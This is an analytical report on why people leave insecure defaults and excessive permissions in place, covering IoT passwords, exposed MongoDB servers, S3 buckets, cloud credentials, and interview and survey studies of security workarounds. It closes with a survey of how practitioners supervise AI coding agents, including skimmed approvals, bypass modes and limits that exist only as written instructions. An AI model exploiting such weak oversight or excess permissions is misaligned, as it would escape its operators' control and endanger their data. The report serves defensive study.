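Printers and other office devices allow a fairly clean comparison between makers. Kumar and colleagues found that, among devices with FTP switched on, the login was weak on 92% of HP's and 97% of Kyocera's, so HP's customers were hardly more careful. But FTP was on in only 7% of HP devices, compared with 92% of Kyocera's. Multiplying the two rates gives a weak FTP login on about 7% of all HP devices and about 89% of all Kyocera devices. The gap most likely comes from whether each maker ships its devices with FTP on, although the scans did not record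 who had switched it on.

Data on TP-Link routers, the most common brand worldwide in the sample, partly support the opposite conclusion. About 1.2 million of them had a guessable password on the settings page, and in 99.6% of those cases the username and password were both "admin". The share of TP-Link routers with a guessable password was 49% in Eastern Europe but 17% in North America. (One passage in the study gives 6% for North America, which would widen the gap.) If the routers were the same in both regions, somebody was changing the password more often in North America.

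That somebody may have been the owner, or an internet provider that set up the router before delivery. TP-Link may also have sold different models in the two regions. But changing a password takes minutes and should take about as long in both places, so the work involved can't explain much of the gap. Differences in knowledge, habit and help from others are more likely explanations.

*Next Gen Mirai*, by Martin and Bräunlein, allows a rough split of the blame between camera makers and owners. The researchers tried common passwords on internet cameras that used two online services and estimated from samples that 814,000 could be accessed this way. About 94% of these still had the maker's default, "888888" or "123". The other 6% had "123456", which the researchers present as an example of users choosing badly. The slides list only one badly chosen password for each service, so the owners' share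 is probably higher than 6%, but makers' defaults still accounted for most of the exposed cameras.

When devices ship with a bad default, some owners fix it, but the maker's choice determines how secure the rest are. If every TP-Link router had left the factory with its own random password, "admin" would not have opened those 1.2 million routers, even if their owners had done nothing. In *How Software Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023), the US agency CISA likewise tells makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, for example by giving each device a unique setup password or one that expires.

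### MongoDB before and after the safe default

Owners of open MongoDB databases had a much stronger reason to act than camera owners, because the database owners were exposing their own data, while the camera owners mostly exposed other people to harm.

Early MongoDB packages accepted connections on every network address the machine had and did not require a password. Without a firewall, anyone on the internet could read or delete all the data. Roman Shtylman reported the problem to the developers in February 2012. Shodan found that the company took more than two years to change the default to localhost, an address that only programs on the same machine can reach, and that version 2.4.14, from April 2015, seemed to be the last with the old setting.

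Shodan counted nearly 30,000 open MongoDB servers in 2015. By December, according to Shodan's *It's Still the Data, Stupid!*, there were at least 35,000. The most common version among them was 3.0.7, which was supposed to be secure by default. Shodan concluded that many people were making the default settings less secure, or had upgraded MongoDB but kept an old configuration file.

A third possibility is that some of the people who seemed to have overridden a safe default never had one. ITPro's *26,000 unsecured MongoDB servers hit by ransomware* (2017) quotes a statement in which MongoDB tied the earlier protection to two Linux package formats, RPM and deb. Anyone who installed version 3.0 another way could still have got the old, unsafe default without changing anything.

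In late December 2016, attackers began deleting the contents of these databases and leaving notes that demanded payment, typically 0.2 bitcoin in the first attacks. Within weeks they had hit more than 33,000 databases, according to SecurityWeek's *MongoDB Tightens Security Amid New Database Attacks*. Several attackers overwrote one another's notes, and the security news site Krebs on Security (2017) found that virtually none of the victims who paid got their files back.

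Many victims were using settings they had not chosen themselves. Sophos' *Thousands of MongoDB databases compromised and held to ransom* (2017) cited two researchers tracking the attacks, Victor Gevers and Niall Merrigan, who warned that the targets were old installations on cloud hosts, mostly on Amazon's service and with a default configuration. Shodan had earlier guessed that cloud companies were slow to update the ready-made images customers use to start a server. If so, a customer could install an unsafe version long after MongoDB had released a safer one.

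The attacks continued despite the publicity. Security Affairs' *MongoDB improves security amid new wave of ransom-attacks* reported that a new wave hit 26,000 servers in September 2017, and that the researchers had by then counted almost 76,000 compromised databases. This fits poorly with the idea that people add protection once their own losses are large. But the scans can't show whether the September victims had heard of the January attacks or knew that their own databases were open.

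MongoDB then made the server program itself accept only local connections by default, however it was installed. The change came in a development version in May 2017 and in the production release, 3.6, late that year. MongoDB's ticket *Bind to localhost by default* explains that people running small deployments and tests could then use the database on their own machine without opening it to the internet. Administrators can restore remote connections with a single option. The change did not make passwords mandatory, so anyone who uses that option without setting up logins or a firewall is as exposed as before.

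The next comparable count is in *MongoDB Ransom Isn't Back* (Morag, 2026). Morag, who works for the security vendor Flare, used Shodan in January 2026 and found more than 200,000 visible MongoDB servers. About 3,100 of them were fully open, roughly 91% fewer than in December 2015.

The safe default probably helped, but the two counts can't show how much. Morag may have defined an open server differently from Shodan. Over the same ten years, owners retired old machines, attackers wiped databases that their owners may never have restored, and cloud companies may have tightened their network settings.

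A new default doesn't change a server that is already running, and an upgrade can keep the old configuration file. This is consistent with eWeek's (2017) report that the number of open databases had not fallen by January 2017, after the first, partial fix. Of the 11,304 servers running the five most common versions in Shodan's December 2015 count, 7,038 ran a release of version 2.4, which predates the fix. Old installations were therefore a large part of the problem, though not all of it.

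A proper test would compare the share of open servers among those first installed before version 3.6 and those first installed after it. Version numbers only approximate this, because they show the last upgrade rather than the first installation. Shodan's version data may also be unreliable. In the first count, 40% of open servers ran the very old version 1.8.1, but a few months later that version was not among the top five. Either thousands of those servers disappeared while the total was rising, or one of the readings was wrong.

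Some of the remaining exposure comes from people who publish software with the safe default already changed. Over three months, Morag found 763 container images (ready-made packages of software that others can download and run) whose start command told MongoDB to listen on every address. Most had only a few hundred downloads, but two projects had more than 15,000 each. Developers probably change the default because localhost inside a container means the container itself, so local-only listening can stop an application in a neighbouring container from reaching the database. The image doesn't expose anything until someone also opens the port to the outside, but a person who copies both steps from a tutorial may never learn that a safe default existed.

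Fewer servers are open now, but leaving one open is no less harmful. Morag set up open MongoDB honeypots in several places, and all of them had ransom notes within days. Of the 3,100 open servers, 46% had already lost their data. *The Hidden Ransomware Economy Running on Exposed Databases* (Paganini, 2026) describes a five-year study with a far higher rate, 3,525 out of 3,532. Morag suggests that some owners of the intact databases had paid, but this seems unlikely to explain the difference, because 318 of the 512 attacker bitcoin wallets traced in the longer study had never received anything. The two projects probably selected their servers differently.

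Almost none of these data are specific to small operators. The exception is the anecdote that started Morag's research, about a security test at a small or medium-sized business with twelve MongoDB databases, two of which were open to the internet and already contained ransom notes.

### Laws against default passwords

The first of two laws that followed Mirai, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 327* (2018), took effect in January 2020 and requires makers of connected devices to include "a reasonable security feature". If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the maker can meet this requirement by giving each device a unique password or by making the user create a new login before first use. This is a safe harbour rather than a ban on shared default passwords, since a maker could argue that some other feature is reasonable.

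Only California's Attorney General and local government lawyers can enforce the state's connected device law, so a customer can't sue under it. The law sets no specific penalties, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *California passes new connected device cybersecurity law*. It covers only physical objects, which leaves out a database or an AI agent that someone downloads.

Britain's rules are more direct. *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* (2023), a set of regulations in force since April 2024, requires passwords on consumer devices to be unique to each product or chosen by the user. Makers can't meet this requirement with sequential passwords such as "password1" and "password2". The penalty for serious breaches can reach £10 million or 4% of the company's revenue, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to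 know about the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure*.

The British rule does not apply while a device is in its factory state, so a maker may still use one shared password for first set-up if the user then gets or chooses another. The commentary *The teeth of the UK's IoT security legislation* calls this practical but not ideal. Both laws also let the user choose the new password, even a weak one such as "123456".

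Evidence of compliance is limited. *Cyber security of consumer IoT*, the British government's manufacturer survey, checked public information about 70 companies and judged 32 of them (46%) at least somewhat compliant with the password rules. Some firms in the survey were still planning when to introduce the required measures, so the figure is better read as a starting point than as an effect of the law. It also relies on what companies publish, not on tests of their products. The regulator's guidance page, *Regulations*, describes its approach as "pragmatic and proportionate" and says it allows for how new the law is.

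Attack traffic continues. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* cites a Cloudflare count in which Mirai-based attacks were the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack in early 2025. *Analyzing Unsolicited Internet Traffic*, which examined ten days of network telescope data from January 2025, found that scanners still concentrated on old devices with Telnet. This is weak evidence that the laws don't work, because scanning takes so few resources that attackers will continue as long as a few devices respond, and most of the world's devices are outside both jurisdictions.

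The more serious objection is that such laws apply only to new products. If people keep a router for eight years and replace routers at an even rate, about two-thirds of the routers in British homes when the rules took effect would still be there at the end of 2026. Unit 42, a security research group, described botnets targeting TP-Link routers that no longer receive updates. Attackers must log in to exploit the underlying flaw, and an unchanged factory password lets them do so. TP-Link left the fix to owners, advising them to replace the routers and not to use default logins.

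The objection is right about the delay, but companies that still control a device can update it sooner. When a Mirai variant attacked Deutsche Telekom's routers in November 2016, the company fixed them through automatic updates, and its customers had to do very little.

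## Public storage and excess permissions in cloud accounts

Amazon's storage service, S3, has always had safer default settings than the early MongoDB packages. When a customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, creates a bucket (a named container for files), only the customer's own account can open it at first. Companies have still exposed private files in S3 many times. In each case someone had changed those settings, probably because opening a bucket to everyone takes less work than opening it to only the right people.

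### How Amazon decides who can open a file

Suppose the online shop keeps its product photos and customer exports in one bucket and wants website visitors to see the photos.

The shop could use an access control list (ACL), which names who may read or change a bucket or a single file, but it would have to attach one to every photo. An ACL can also name a group called "AuthenticatedUsers", which sounds like the shop's staff but means anyone with an AWS account.

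The shop could instead write a bucket policy, a set of rules that can cover many files at once with a wildcard. A policy that lets everyone read `photos/*` does what the shop wants. If the shop writes `*` instead, the policy looks much the same and the photos load just as well, but the customer exports also become public.

Either method is enough to open a file, so an owner who checks only the policy can miss an ACL. In 2018 AWS added a third layer called Block Public Access, which has four switches, two for ACLs and two for policies. In each pair, one switch rejects new public grants and the other cancels the effect of existing ones. The owner can set them for a bucket or for the whole account. According to AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage*, S3 applies the strictest combination of the bucket and account settings, so a lax bucket setting can't undo a strict account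 setting. For this purpose, S3 treats a policy as public unless it limits access to fixed values, such as named accounts or a fairly narrow range of network addresses.

### Buckets open to strangers in 2018

Continella, Polino and colleagues (2018), in *There's a Hole in that Bucket!*, measured how often strangers could get into S3 buckets before that third layer existed. They assembled 8.8 million possible bucket names from dictionary words, acronyms, links on popular websites and records of past address lookups, and found that 240,461 of them existed. They tested read access by requesting only the headers of up to 30 random files per bucket, and write access by uploading a short text file with a warning to the owner and instructions for fixing the problem.

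Strangers could list the files in 14.2% of the buckets, read at least some files in 11.4% and write to 2.7%. Among the readable buckets, 249 held database dumps, and others held what looked like private keys, backups and password databases. The researchers judged by file extension and did not open the files, so some may have been harmless. They also found 175 websites that attackers could deface by replacing files in a writable bucket, and 39 that loaded scripts, documents or other files that attackers could replace with malicious ones.

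Many public buckets exist to serve websites, so public access isn't necessarily a mistake. The 2.7% that anyone could write to are harder to justify. The true share may have been higher, because more than half of the sample came from guessed names, and *Stratosphere* (2023) later found that public buckets with dangerous permissions were twice as likely as other public buckets to have a hard-to-guess name. That project adapted password-cracking methods to predict bucket names and covered 2.1 million buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba, with data up to January 2021. It found sensitive files in 10.6% of the public buckets.

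Some mistakes came from settings that contradicted each other. Continella and colleagues found 93 buckets that blocked strangers from writing files but let them rewrite the access control list (ACL). An attacker could grant themselves access, change the files and then restore the old ACL. *Stratosphere* found 636 AWS buckets that were nominally private but let anyone change their permissions, and none at Google or Alibaba. It attributes the difference to S3 having over 100 separate permissions, compared with 14 at Google and three simple settings at Alibaba.

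This explanation fits the contradictory buckets well. A menu with three options stops people from combining settings badly, but they can still pick the most open one. Among public buckets whose permissions the researchers could read, strangers could add or delete files in 57% at Alibaba, 13% at AWS and 6% at Google. The Alibaba figure comes from only 123 buckets, 0.5% of its public ones, and they may be unusual.

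### Warnings, an option and a default

AWS first tried warnings. In July 2017 it emailed the owners of public buckets. It also added a "Public" label to its console (the website where customers manage their accounts) and made an automated permissions check free. *Stratosphere* found that the share of vulnerable AWS buckets dipped around 2017–2018, then rose within a year. Part of the apparent rise may come from dating buckets by their creation or last update, since owners had had more time to notice and close the older ones.

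Strangers who scanned for open buckets also left warnings. The researchers found 7,475 warning files in 4,769 writable buckets. In 46% of cases, the owner kept uploading files after the warning. Buckets that received a warning in 2020 were 1.3 times as likely as unwarned ones to turn private or disappear in the month after the researchers' scan, while buckets warned in earlier years were up to seven times less likely to. Any owner who acted on a 2019 warning had closed the bucket before the scan, so the older group consisted of people who had already ignored a warning. Its lower rate therefore doesn't show that warnings lose their effect over time.

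AWS introduced Block Public Access in late 2018, free of charge. Its *Amazon S3 Block Public Access* announced that new buckets created in the console would have all four of the feature's settings turned on by default. The feature was optional for existing buckets and for new ones that customers created with scripts or templates, though people usually describe it as optional for all buckets until 2023. AWS's *Heads-Up* extended the default to every new bucket from April 2023. A freelancer who creates buckets in the console may therefore have had the safe default more than four years before a company that uses scripts or templates.

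The best adoption figures come from Datadog, which sells cloud monitoring and security software and analyses its own customers' accounts. Its *State of Cloud Security* (2023) reported that the share of S3 buckets with public access blocked rose from 52% in October 2022 to 72% a year later. Datadog acknowledged that its customers are probably more careful than average. The 2024 edition put the share at 79% in September 2024. Adoption was levelling off by 2025, according to Datadog's *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2025).

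After almost four years, a free control that takes a few clicks covered about half the buckets in a fairly careful group, even with help from the console default. Coverage then rose by 20 points in the year when the full default arrived. That default can't explain most of this rise by itself, because it applied only to new buckets. For new buckets alone to cut the unprotected share from 48% to 28%, the total number of buckets would have had to grow by about 71% in one year, with every new one protected. Unless owners deleted many old buckets, many owners must have switched on the block for existing ones, which a single account-wide setting does at once. Datadog's sample may also have changed, since it grew from some 600 organisations in 2022 to thousands in 2023.

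The share of buckets that were actually public fell only from 1.5% in 2023 to 1.48% in 2024. Datadog's 2022 figure was 2%, but it used a different definition. Most of the new blocks were probably applied to buckets that were already private. They may still have prevented later mistakes, which a count of public buckets on a given day can't detect. Many of the remaining public buckets may be public on purpose.

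Microsoft made a similar block the default for storage accounts created after November 2023 on Azure, its cloud service. The share of Azure storage containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6% in a year, and Datadog attributes much of the drop to the new default. This is better evidence than the AWS figures because exposure itself fell, but there was also more room for it to fall.

None of these comparisons has a control group. News of leaks, better scanning tools and a changing customer base could all have moved the numbers in the same direction, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects from that of the default. AWS accidentally created a better test between 2018 and 2023, when the same customer could have both protected buckets created in the console and unprotected ones created by a script. Comparing how many of each became public would remove much of the difference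 in awareness, though scripted buckets may also serve different purposes.

### Why people grant too much

Bucket settings are part of the larger problem of deciding what each identity in a cloud account may do. Every program that works in the account, including an AI agent, acts through an identity. Security engineers recommend least privilege, which means granting each identity only the permissions its work requires.

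The shop's agent might need to upload a weekly sales report to one bucket, so the operator grants it permission to do that and nothing else. The first run fails because the upload program lists the bucket's contents before it starts, which requires a separate permission. The operator adds it, and the next run fails because the bucket encrypts its files and the agent may not use the key. Each missing permission shows up only when the program reaches the step that needs it, so a gap that affects the year-end accounts could stay hidden for eleven months. A policy with an asterisk for the actions and another for the resources allows every action on every resource, so the upload works the first time and no missing permission turns up later.

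Operators notice when they grant too few permissions because requests fail, but excess permissions cause no symptoms until an attacker or a confused agent uses them. Datadog's *State of AWS Security* (2022) suggests that teams loosen their policies after "one too many 'access denied' errors". This is the company's interpretation rather than a measurement, though it fits that pattern. In the same study, 36% of organisations that used S3 had at least one public bucket.

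Ready-made policies save some of this work, but their names can mislead. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of AWSMarketplaceFullAccess, which sounds like permission to buy software but also lets its holder launch a virtual machine, attach a powerful role to it and take over the whole account.

Tools can help by tracking which permissions are used. One called iamlive records the permissions a program uses during development, and AWS offers an analyser that compares the permissions an identity holds with those it has used. Neither can identify permissions needed only by a job that hasn't run yet. Google has a comparable service, but since January 2024 it has limited access to customers that use Security Command Center across their whole organisation, which many small operators probably don't.

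Datadog found in 2023 that 23% of its customers' virtual machines on AWS had administrator rights or other highly sensitive permissions. A year later the figure was a little over 18%. The most common type was broad access to data, such as the right to read every bucket in the account. Datadog classified permissions by how dangerous they were, without checking what each machine needed, so the figures may well include machines that need this access, such as backup servers.

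In 2024, 33% of virtual machines on Google Cloud had sensitive permissions, all through a default account that Google supplies. The machines' owners had kept that account rather than trying to write a narrower policy and giving up.

Unused credentials show the gap between granted and used access more directly. In Datadog's 2024 data, 60% of IAM users (named identities in an AWS account, for people or programs) had an active access key more than a year old. Over half of those users had credentials unused for more than 90 days. At least three in ten IAM users therefore had access they were not using. Deleting a key takes seconds, but someone first has to check that nothing depends on it.

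Old keys are becoming more common at two of the three large cloud providers. According to Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), the share of AWS IAM users with keys more than three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. The equivalent share at Google rose from about 17% to 29%, while Microsoft's fell from about 17% in 2024 to 13%.

The 2026 edition also shows that an unsafe default can remain in place at most organisations. Microsoft's AI service on Azure comes with long-lived keys switched on, and 97% of organisations leave them on. Only 17% of organisations that use Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, use its long-lived keys. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because an organisation can leave keys switched on without ever using them. But where the keys are left on, any developer can get one without asking for it.

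### A safer way for virtual machines to get credentials

A virtual machine on AWS gets temporary credentials by sending a request to the instance metadata service at a local address. In the service's original version, a simple web request was enough. This was dangerous because attackers can sometimes trick a web application into fetching an address they choose and showing them the result. If they chose the metadata address, they received the machine's credentials. Datadog lists the breach at the bank Capital One among the incidents that involved this technique.

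In 2019, AWS released IMDSv2, a second version of its instance metadata service. It requires a program to send a different type of request to obtain a token, then present the token when it asks for credentials. Most applications that an attacker tricks into requesting credentials can send only the simple kind of request, so the attack fails. But machines still accepted the old method unless the owner disabled it.

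Datadog's figures for its customers' machines show how slowly enforcement spread:

| Data from | All machines enforcing IMDSv2 | Recently launched machines | Machines over a year old | Machines that used only IMDSv2 for two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 7% | – | – | – |
| Autumn 2023 | 21% | 31% | 13% | 73% |
| September 2024 | 32% | 42% | 10% | 70% |
| 2025 | about half | – | – | – |

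The last column makes this a good case for testing explanations. In 2024, at least 38% of all machines used only the safe method but still accepted the older, unsafe one. Their owners could apparently have blocked the unsafe method without breaking anything and with almost no ongoing effort.

This counts against the simplest version of the provisioning-friction argument, in which people skip a control because it is a burden to live with. Ignorance explains the gap well, and so does the work of finding out. An owner has to check a machine's logs to learn whether it is in the harmless 38%, and two weeks without any use of the old method don't rule out a monthly job that still relies on it.

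Changes to defaults probably explain much of the rise in enforcement. In late 2022 AWS began letting the publishers of machine images (the templates from which customers launch machines) turn enforcement on in advance, and it turned it on for its own popular Amazon Linux 2023. In March 2024 it added a setting that covers all future machines in a region. The difference between new and old machines on the same date is better evidence of the effect of defaults than the rise over time, because publicity about the problem reaches the owners of both. The comparison is still imperfect, because teams that relaunch their machines every few weeks tend to have better automation, and their machines rarely last long enough to count as old.

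In 2024, 23% of Datadog's customers enforced IMDSv2 on every machine and 22% enforced it on none. Datadog doesn't break this down by organisation size and probably has few freelancers as customers, so its figures can't show whether small operators lag behind.

### Microsoft's defaults for logging in

Of the cloud measures covered here, Microsoft's security defaults come closest to being aimed at small operators. Since October 2019, new tenants (a tenant is an organisation's own space in Microsoft's cloud, with its user accounts) have started with a set of protections switched on, mainly multi-factor authentication. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, says the defaults give even an organisation with no IT team basic protection with little effort.

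Microsoft explained the change by saying that new customers look for the shortest path to working email and shared documents, and "won't configure security settings until they've been hacked." This looks like present bias, although these customers may simply not know that the settings exist.

The programme covered 60,000 new tenants by January 2020 and over 30 million organisations by May 2022. SC Media reports Microsoft's claim that these organisations suffered 80% fewer compromises than its tenants overall. Microsoft was promoting its own product, and the comparison has no control group. The protected organisations were mostly newer and perhaps smaller, with fewer old accounts and forgotten passwords. If Microsoft counted compromised organisations rather than compromised accounts, having fewer staff would by itself lower their compromise rate. However, the overall population includes the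 protected tenants, which makes the difference look smaller than it was. Some of the reduction is surely real, because multi-factor authentication stops an attacker who has only a password.

The share of customers who keep the protection is more useful for judging effort. Microsoft reports that it enabled security defaults for 20 million customers on free tenants and that 94% have left them on, even though people have to register a phone or an app and sometimes respond to a prompt, and an administrator can switch the defaults off. Some of the 94% may be abandoned tenants, and paying customers may behave differently because they can write their own login rules. Even so, it is hard to believe that close to 94% of small organisations would have set up multi-factor authentication themselves.

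### Broken workloads, opt-outs and old accounts

A safe default moves work from the people who want protection to the people who need an exception. When AWS changed the default for buckets, it warned that customers who needed public buckets or ACLs might have to rewrite their scripts and templates (AWS, 2022). A script that had created a public bucket for years would now stop with an "access denied" error. Other companies' software also had to change. In *Upload to AWS S3 bucket permissions*, a customer of the deployment tool Octopus points out that the tool's standard upload step required an ACL, which AWS had just started to disable.

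The block can also cut off access that was never public. If a policy has one rule for a partner company's account and another that admits everyone, one of the four switches treats the whole policy as public and shuts out the partner too. The owner can fix this by deleting the public rule, but first has to work out that the rule caused the problem.

Old versions of Amazon's programming libraries don't work with IMDSv2 because they support only the original method. Gibbs, who wrote a guide to the migration, adds that programs inside containers can lose access because by default the reply can travel only one step across the network. Datadog says the change is a lot of work for large organisations and cites write-ups by Slack and CRED. A freelancer with one server has far less to check but has nobody to ask if the server stops working.

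AWS deliberately makes it easy to turn off the block on public access. For a single bucket, this takes one command or a few clicks, and someone who only wants their photos to load may copy the command from a web page. Removing the block can expose more than the owner intends, because the block overrides public policies and ACLs without deleting them, and any forgotten ones take effect again once it is gone. AWS recommends setting the block on the whole account, partly because someone allowed to edit a bucket's policy could otherwise give themselves permission to remove that bucket's block.

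Old resources are the largest gap. AWS applied its 2023 default of blocking public access only to new buckets, presumably because changing existing ones would have taken down websites that some of them served. A bucket that someone carelessly made public in 2016 is still public unless its owner has since changed the setting.

Weinert (2022) announced in *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World* that Microsoft would extend security defaults to existing tenants that had set up neither the defaults nor their own login rules. According to CXOToday, the change was expected to reach another 60 million accounts. It was probably less risky than blocking public access to old storage buckets would have been, because an employee who meets an unexpected login prompt can usually follow the instructions on the screen, while a website that loses its images can stay broken until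 someone complains.

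## Interviews and surveys on why people work around security

Scans and cloud records show which protections people leave off, but rarely why. Interviews and surveys can partly explain this by recording the reasons people give and the trade-offs they believe they are making. They also reveal workarounds that leave no trace on a network.

Interviews and surveys are poor evidence of how often people work around security, because people forget and some admissions are embarrassing. They are also weak evidence of why people do it. For example, the owner of an online shop might tell a researcher that the shop's AI agent has full access to the customer database because there was no time to restrict it. That may be true, but an owner who had never heard of read-only accounts would not have set one up even with more time.

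### Shadow security in a large company

*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014) analysed 118 interviews with employees of one multinational company in the United States and Britain. The company advertised the study in its staff newsletter, and the researchers took the first people to respond. Each interview lasted about 50 minutes. The interviewers asked about the company's security policies but didn't press anyone to confess to breaking them. The counts below therefore include only people who brought something up, and the true numbers could be higher.

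All 118 employees in a study by Kirlappos and colleagues understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. Many broke the rules anyway. The researchers use the term "shadow security" for the protections that security-conscious staff devise when they think they can't follow the official policy. One employee was supposed to move files on an encrypted memory stick but didn't have one, so they used an ordinary stick and deleted the files afterwards. This was quicker, though the employee acknowledged it wasn't perfect.

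An operator who tells an agent never to change the database is doing something similar to someone who works around security. Both care about the risk but choose a protection that takes less effort than the one a specialist would recommend. Both may also feel safer than they are, a danger that Kirlappos and colleagues stress.

But the employee had an official control to work around, and most small operators don't. The shop's owner, for example, never had a read-only account that got in the way. The employee also carries out the substitute personally, while the operator relies on the model to do it.

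In the same interviews, thirteen employees described people using colleagues' accounts because it took too long to get their own. One recalled a new team member who waited about four months for access, used other people's logins in the meantime, and left shortly after getting it. An agent that runs on its operator's login is in much the same position as that team member.

Here the delay seems to have caused the borrowing, since people used borrowed logins until the proper access arrived. But the delay came from another department. A freelancer who knows how to create a separate account for an agent can do so without waiting for anyone. The borrowed logins are therefore better evidence about employees who need someone else's approval than about people who run their own systems.

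### Slow access, poor fit, ignorance and convenience

Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019) reviewed 107 academic works for *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* and sorted the causes of shadow IT into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. They cite a finding that 80% of employees use software their IT department hasn't approved, and add that chief information officers vastly underestimate the practice.

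Most of this research can't show how much each cause matters. Of the 107 works, 63 were qualitative, mainly case studies and interviews. Researchers had explained shadow IT with more than 30 theories, and none dominated.

Responses from the multinational's employees give a rough idea of how much each cause mattered, at least in that company. Of the 118 employees who responded, 38 said they sometimes devised their own solutions because IT support was slow to respond or access took too long to set up.

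Employees more often described security measures that didn't fit their work. These measures had blocked the main task of 53 employees, and 43 had used unofficial methods to get around them. When a filter rejected documents from outside the company, for example, staff asked the sender to change the file extension. One employee carried two laptops because neither allowed everything the job required. Quicker set-up wouldn't have helped these people, because the controls blocked legitimate work after they were set up.

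Convenience is harder to separate from the other reasons. Following the rules slowed 47 employees down, but the employee with the memory stick both lacked an encrypted one and preferred the quicker method. Ignorance also played a part. Sixty-two employees said the company communicated poorly about security, and none of the three managers in the sample had received security training, even though managers decided who could see what data.

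Knowing about a risk doesn't always change behaviour. *Mental models of Shadow IT* (Jansen, 2023), a master's thesis on large organisations, starts from an "awareness-action gap", in which employees recognise significant risks but keep using unapproved systems.

Shadow IT now includes AI agents that staff install without telling anyone. An employee who asks the IT department for a scoped credential has to explain what it is for, so someone hiding an agent is likely to give it their own login and rely on a written rule, even if the department could issue a scoped credential in five minutes.

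### How system administrators explain their mistakes

In *Investigating System Operators' Perspective on Security Misconfigurations*, Dietrich, Krombholz and colleagues (2018) studied system administrators, who configure security controls, while employees in other jobs mostly work under controls that someone else has configured. The researchers interviewed six administrators by online chat and used the answers to design a survey, which 221 current and former administrators completed in 2017. Nearly half worked in Germany, and only 8%, or about 18 people, were self-employed.

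When the researchers asked in general terms, 77% of respondents said they had misconfigured something that mattered for security, but 89% admitted to at least one mistake when shown a list of specific ones.

Respondents then ticked the factors that had contributed to misconfigurations they had made or come across:

| Factor | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge | 79% |
| One person solely responsible, with no review | 77% |
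| Lack of experience | 76% |
| Too little testing and quality assurance | 73% |
| Unqualified leadership | 39% |
| Financial decisions | 31% |

Time pressure was also among the more common answers. But these percentages are the share of respondents who had ever seen a factor contribute to a mistake, not the share of mistakes it caused. An administrator who had seen hundreds of mistakes would tick "lack of knowledge" even if it explained only two of them.

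The answer "lack of knowledge" also covers both administrators who have never heard of a control and those who know it exists but not how to set it up. Only the second group faces provisioning friction.

The interviews suggest that effort and ignorance often occur together. One administrator said that anyone setting up a new system has to learn how it works, and that getting it running usually comes before finding the settings that make it secure. Another complained about online tutorials that tell readers to open all their files to every user of the machine. The administrator said experienced people would never do that, "but it's written on the Internet." A small operator who copies an agent's configuration from a tutorial faces the same problem, usually with no colleague to review the result.

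Embarrassment may also distort the answers. Interviewees rarely mentioned leaving default settings in place, yet it was the most common system-related factor in the survey. Dietrich and colleagues suspect that people avoid discussing it because it looks like a personal failure.

The survey also partly tests whether people skip controls because they trust their systems too much. If they do, a scare should prompt them to add protection. After someone discovered a misconfiguration, 71% of respondents thought their company's security had improved, and 53% said an incident had a greater effect than a discovery without one. This suggests that misplaced trust, or a low estimate of the risk, is part of the explanation. But an incident can also persuade managers to provide time and money, which makes controls easier to set up. Some respondents said their companies later reversed the improvements or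 never carried them out.

### How practitioners limit and supervise agents

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on agents in *Let the Agent Do It?*. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners who used tools such as Claude Code, and then surveyed 115 others. They recruited through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents are probably overrepresented.

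Very little of this evidence concerns small operators. Thirteen of the 18 interviewees worked for organisations with more than 500 employees, four for firms with 51 to 500, and one for a startup. The survey didn't ask about employer size, so it can't show whether people in small firms behave differently.

The 107 respondents who answered the questions about permissions could choose several ways of overseeing an agent:

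| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent while it works | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The third row shows that about half of the respondents set limits in advance, but not how many used enforced controls. Salerno and colleagues describe the practice as setting guardrails "through configuration or skills", and skills are reusable instructions that the model reads. An interviewee who had put certain directories and commands off limits could have done it with a deny rule or a written instruction. The share whose limits would hold if the model ignored them could therefore be much lower than half.

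Practitioners paid more attention when they thought more was at stake. Most checked more carefully when a request was to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) or was unexpected (63.6%). Some were more careful at work than on personal projects (30.8%). Nearly all were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds (98.1%), and most were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%). Most would never give an agent sensitive data (61.7%) or administrator rights on the machine (56.1%).

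These answers show that practitioners have sensible views about risk, but not that they act on them. An operator may believe that an agent should never see sensitive data and still run it under an account that can open every file. Some of the survey's answers are also hard to reconcile. Although 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time, and the true figure may well be higher, since Anthropic's logs show users approving almost every prompt.

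Deadlines make this worse. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something decided to read nothing, let the agent generate the code, test it and ship it. Another said they often approve requests without much thought when in a rush. In the survey, 42.1% said they sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. The survey grouped these three reasons in one answer, so it gives no figure for time pressure alone.

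Time pressure makes approval prompts more annoying, but it doesn't necessarily push people away from enforced controls, because there are two ways to get rid of the prompts. An operator can build a sandbox and let the agent work freely inside it, as three of the interviewees seemed to do when they relaxed their attention in controlled environments. Or the operator can turn on bypass mode, as another interviewee sometimes did from the start. Both save time later, but the sandbox takes time to build first. A practitioner whose employer has already built one doesn't face this choice, and most of the interviewees worked for the kind of organisation that can afford to build one.

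Operators who set limits in advance also have to decide what those limits should be. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants could set standing rules for an agent but chose "ask" for most of them, which put the decision off until the agent was running. A simpler settings page wouldn't solve this if the operator doesn't yet know what the agent will need.

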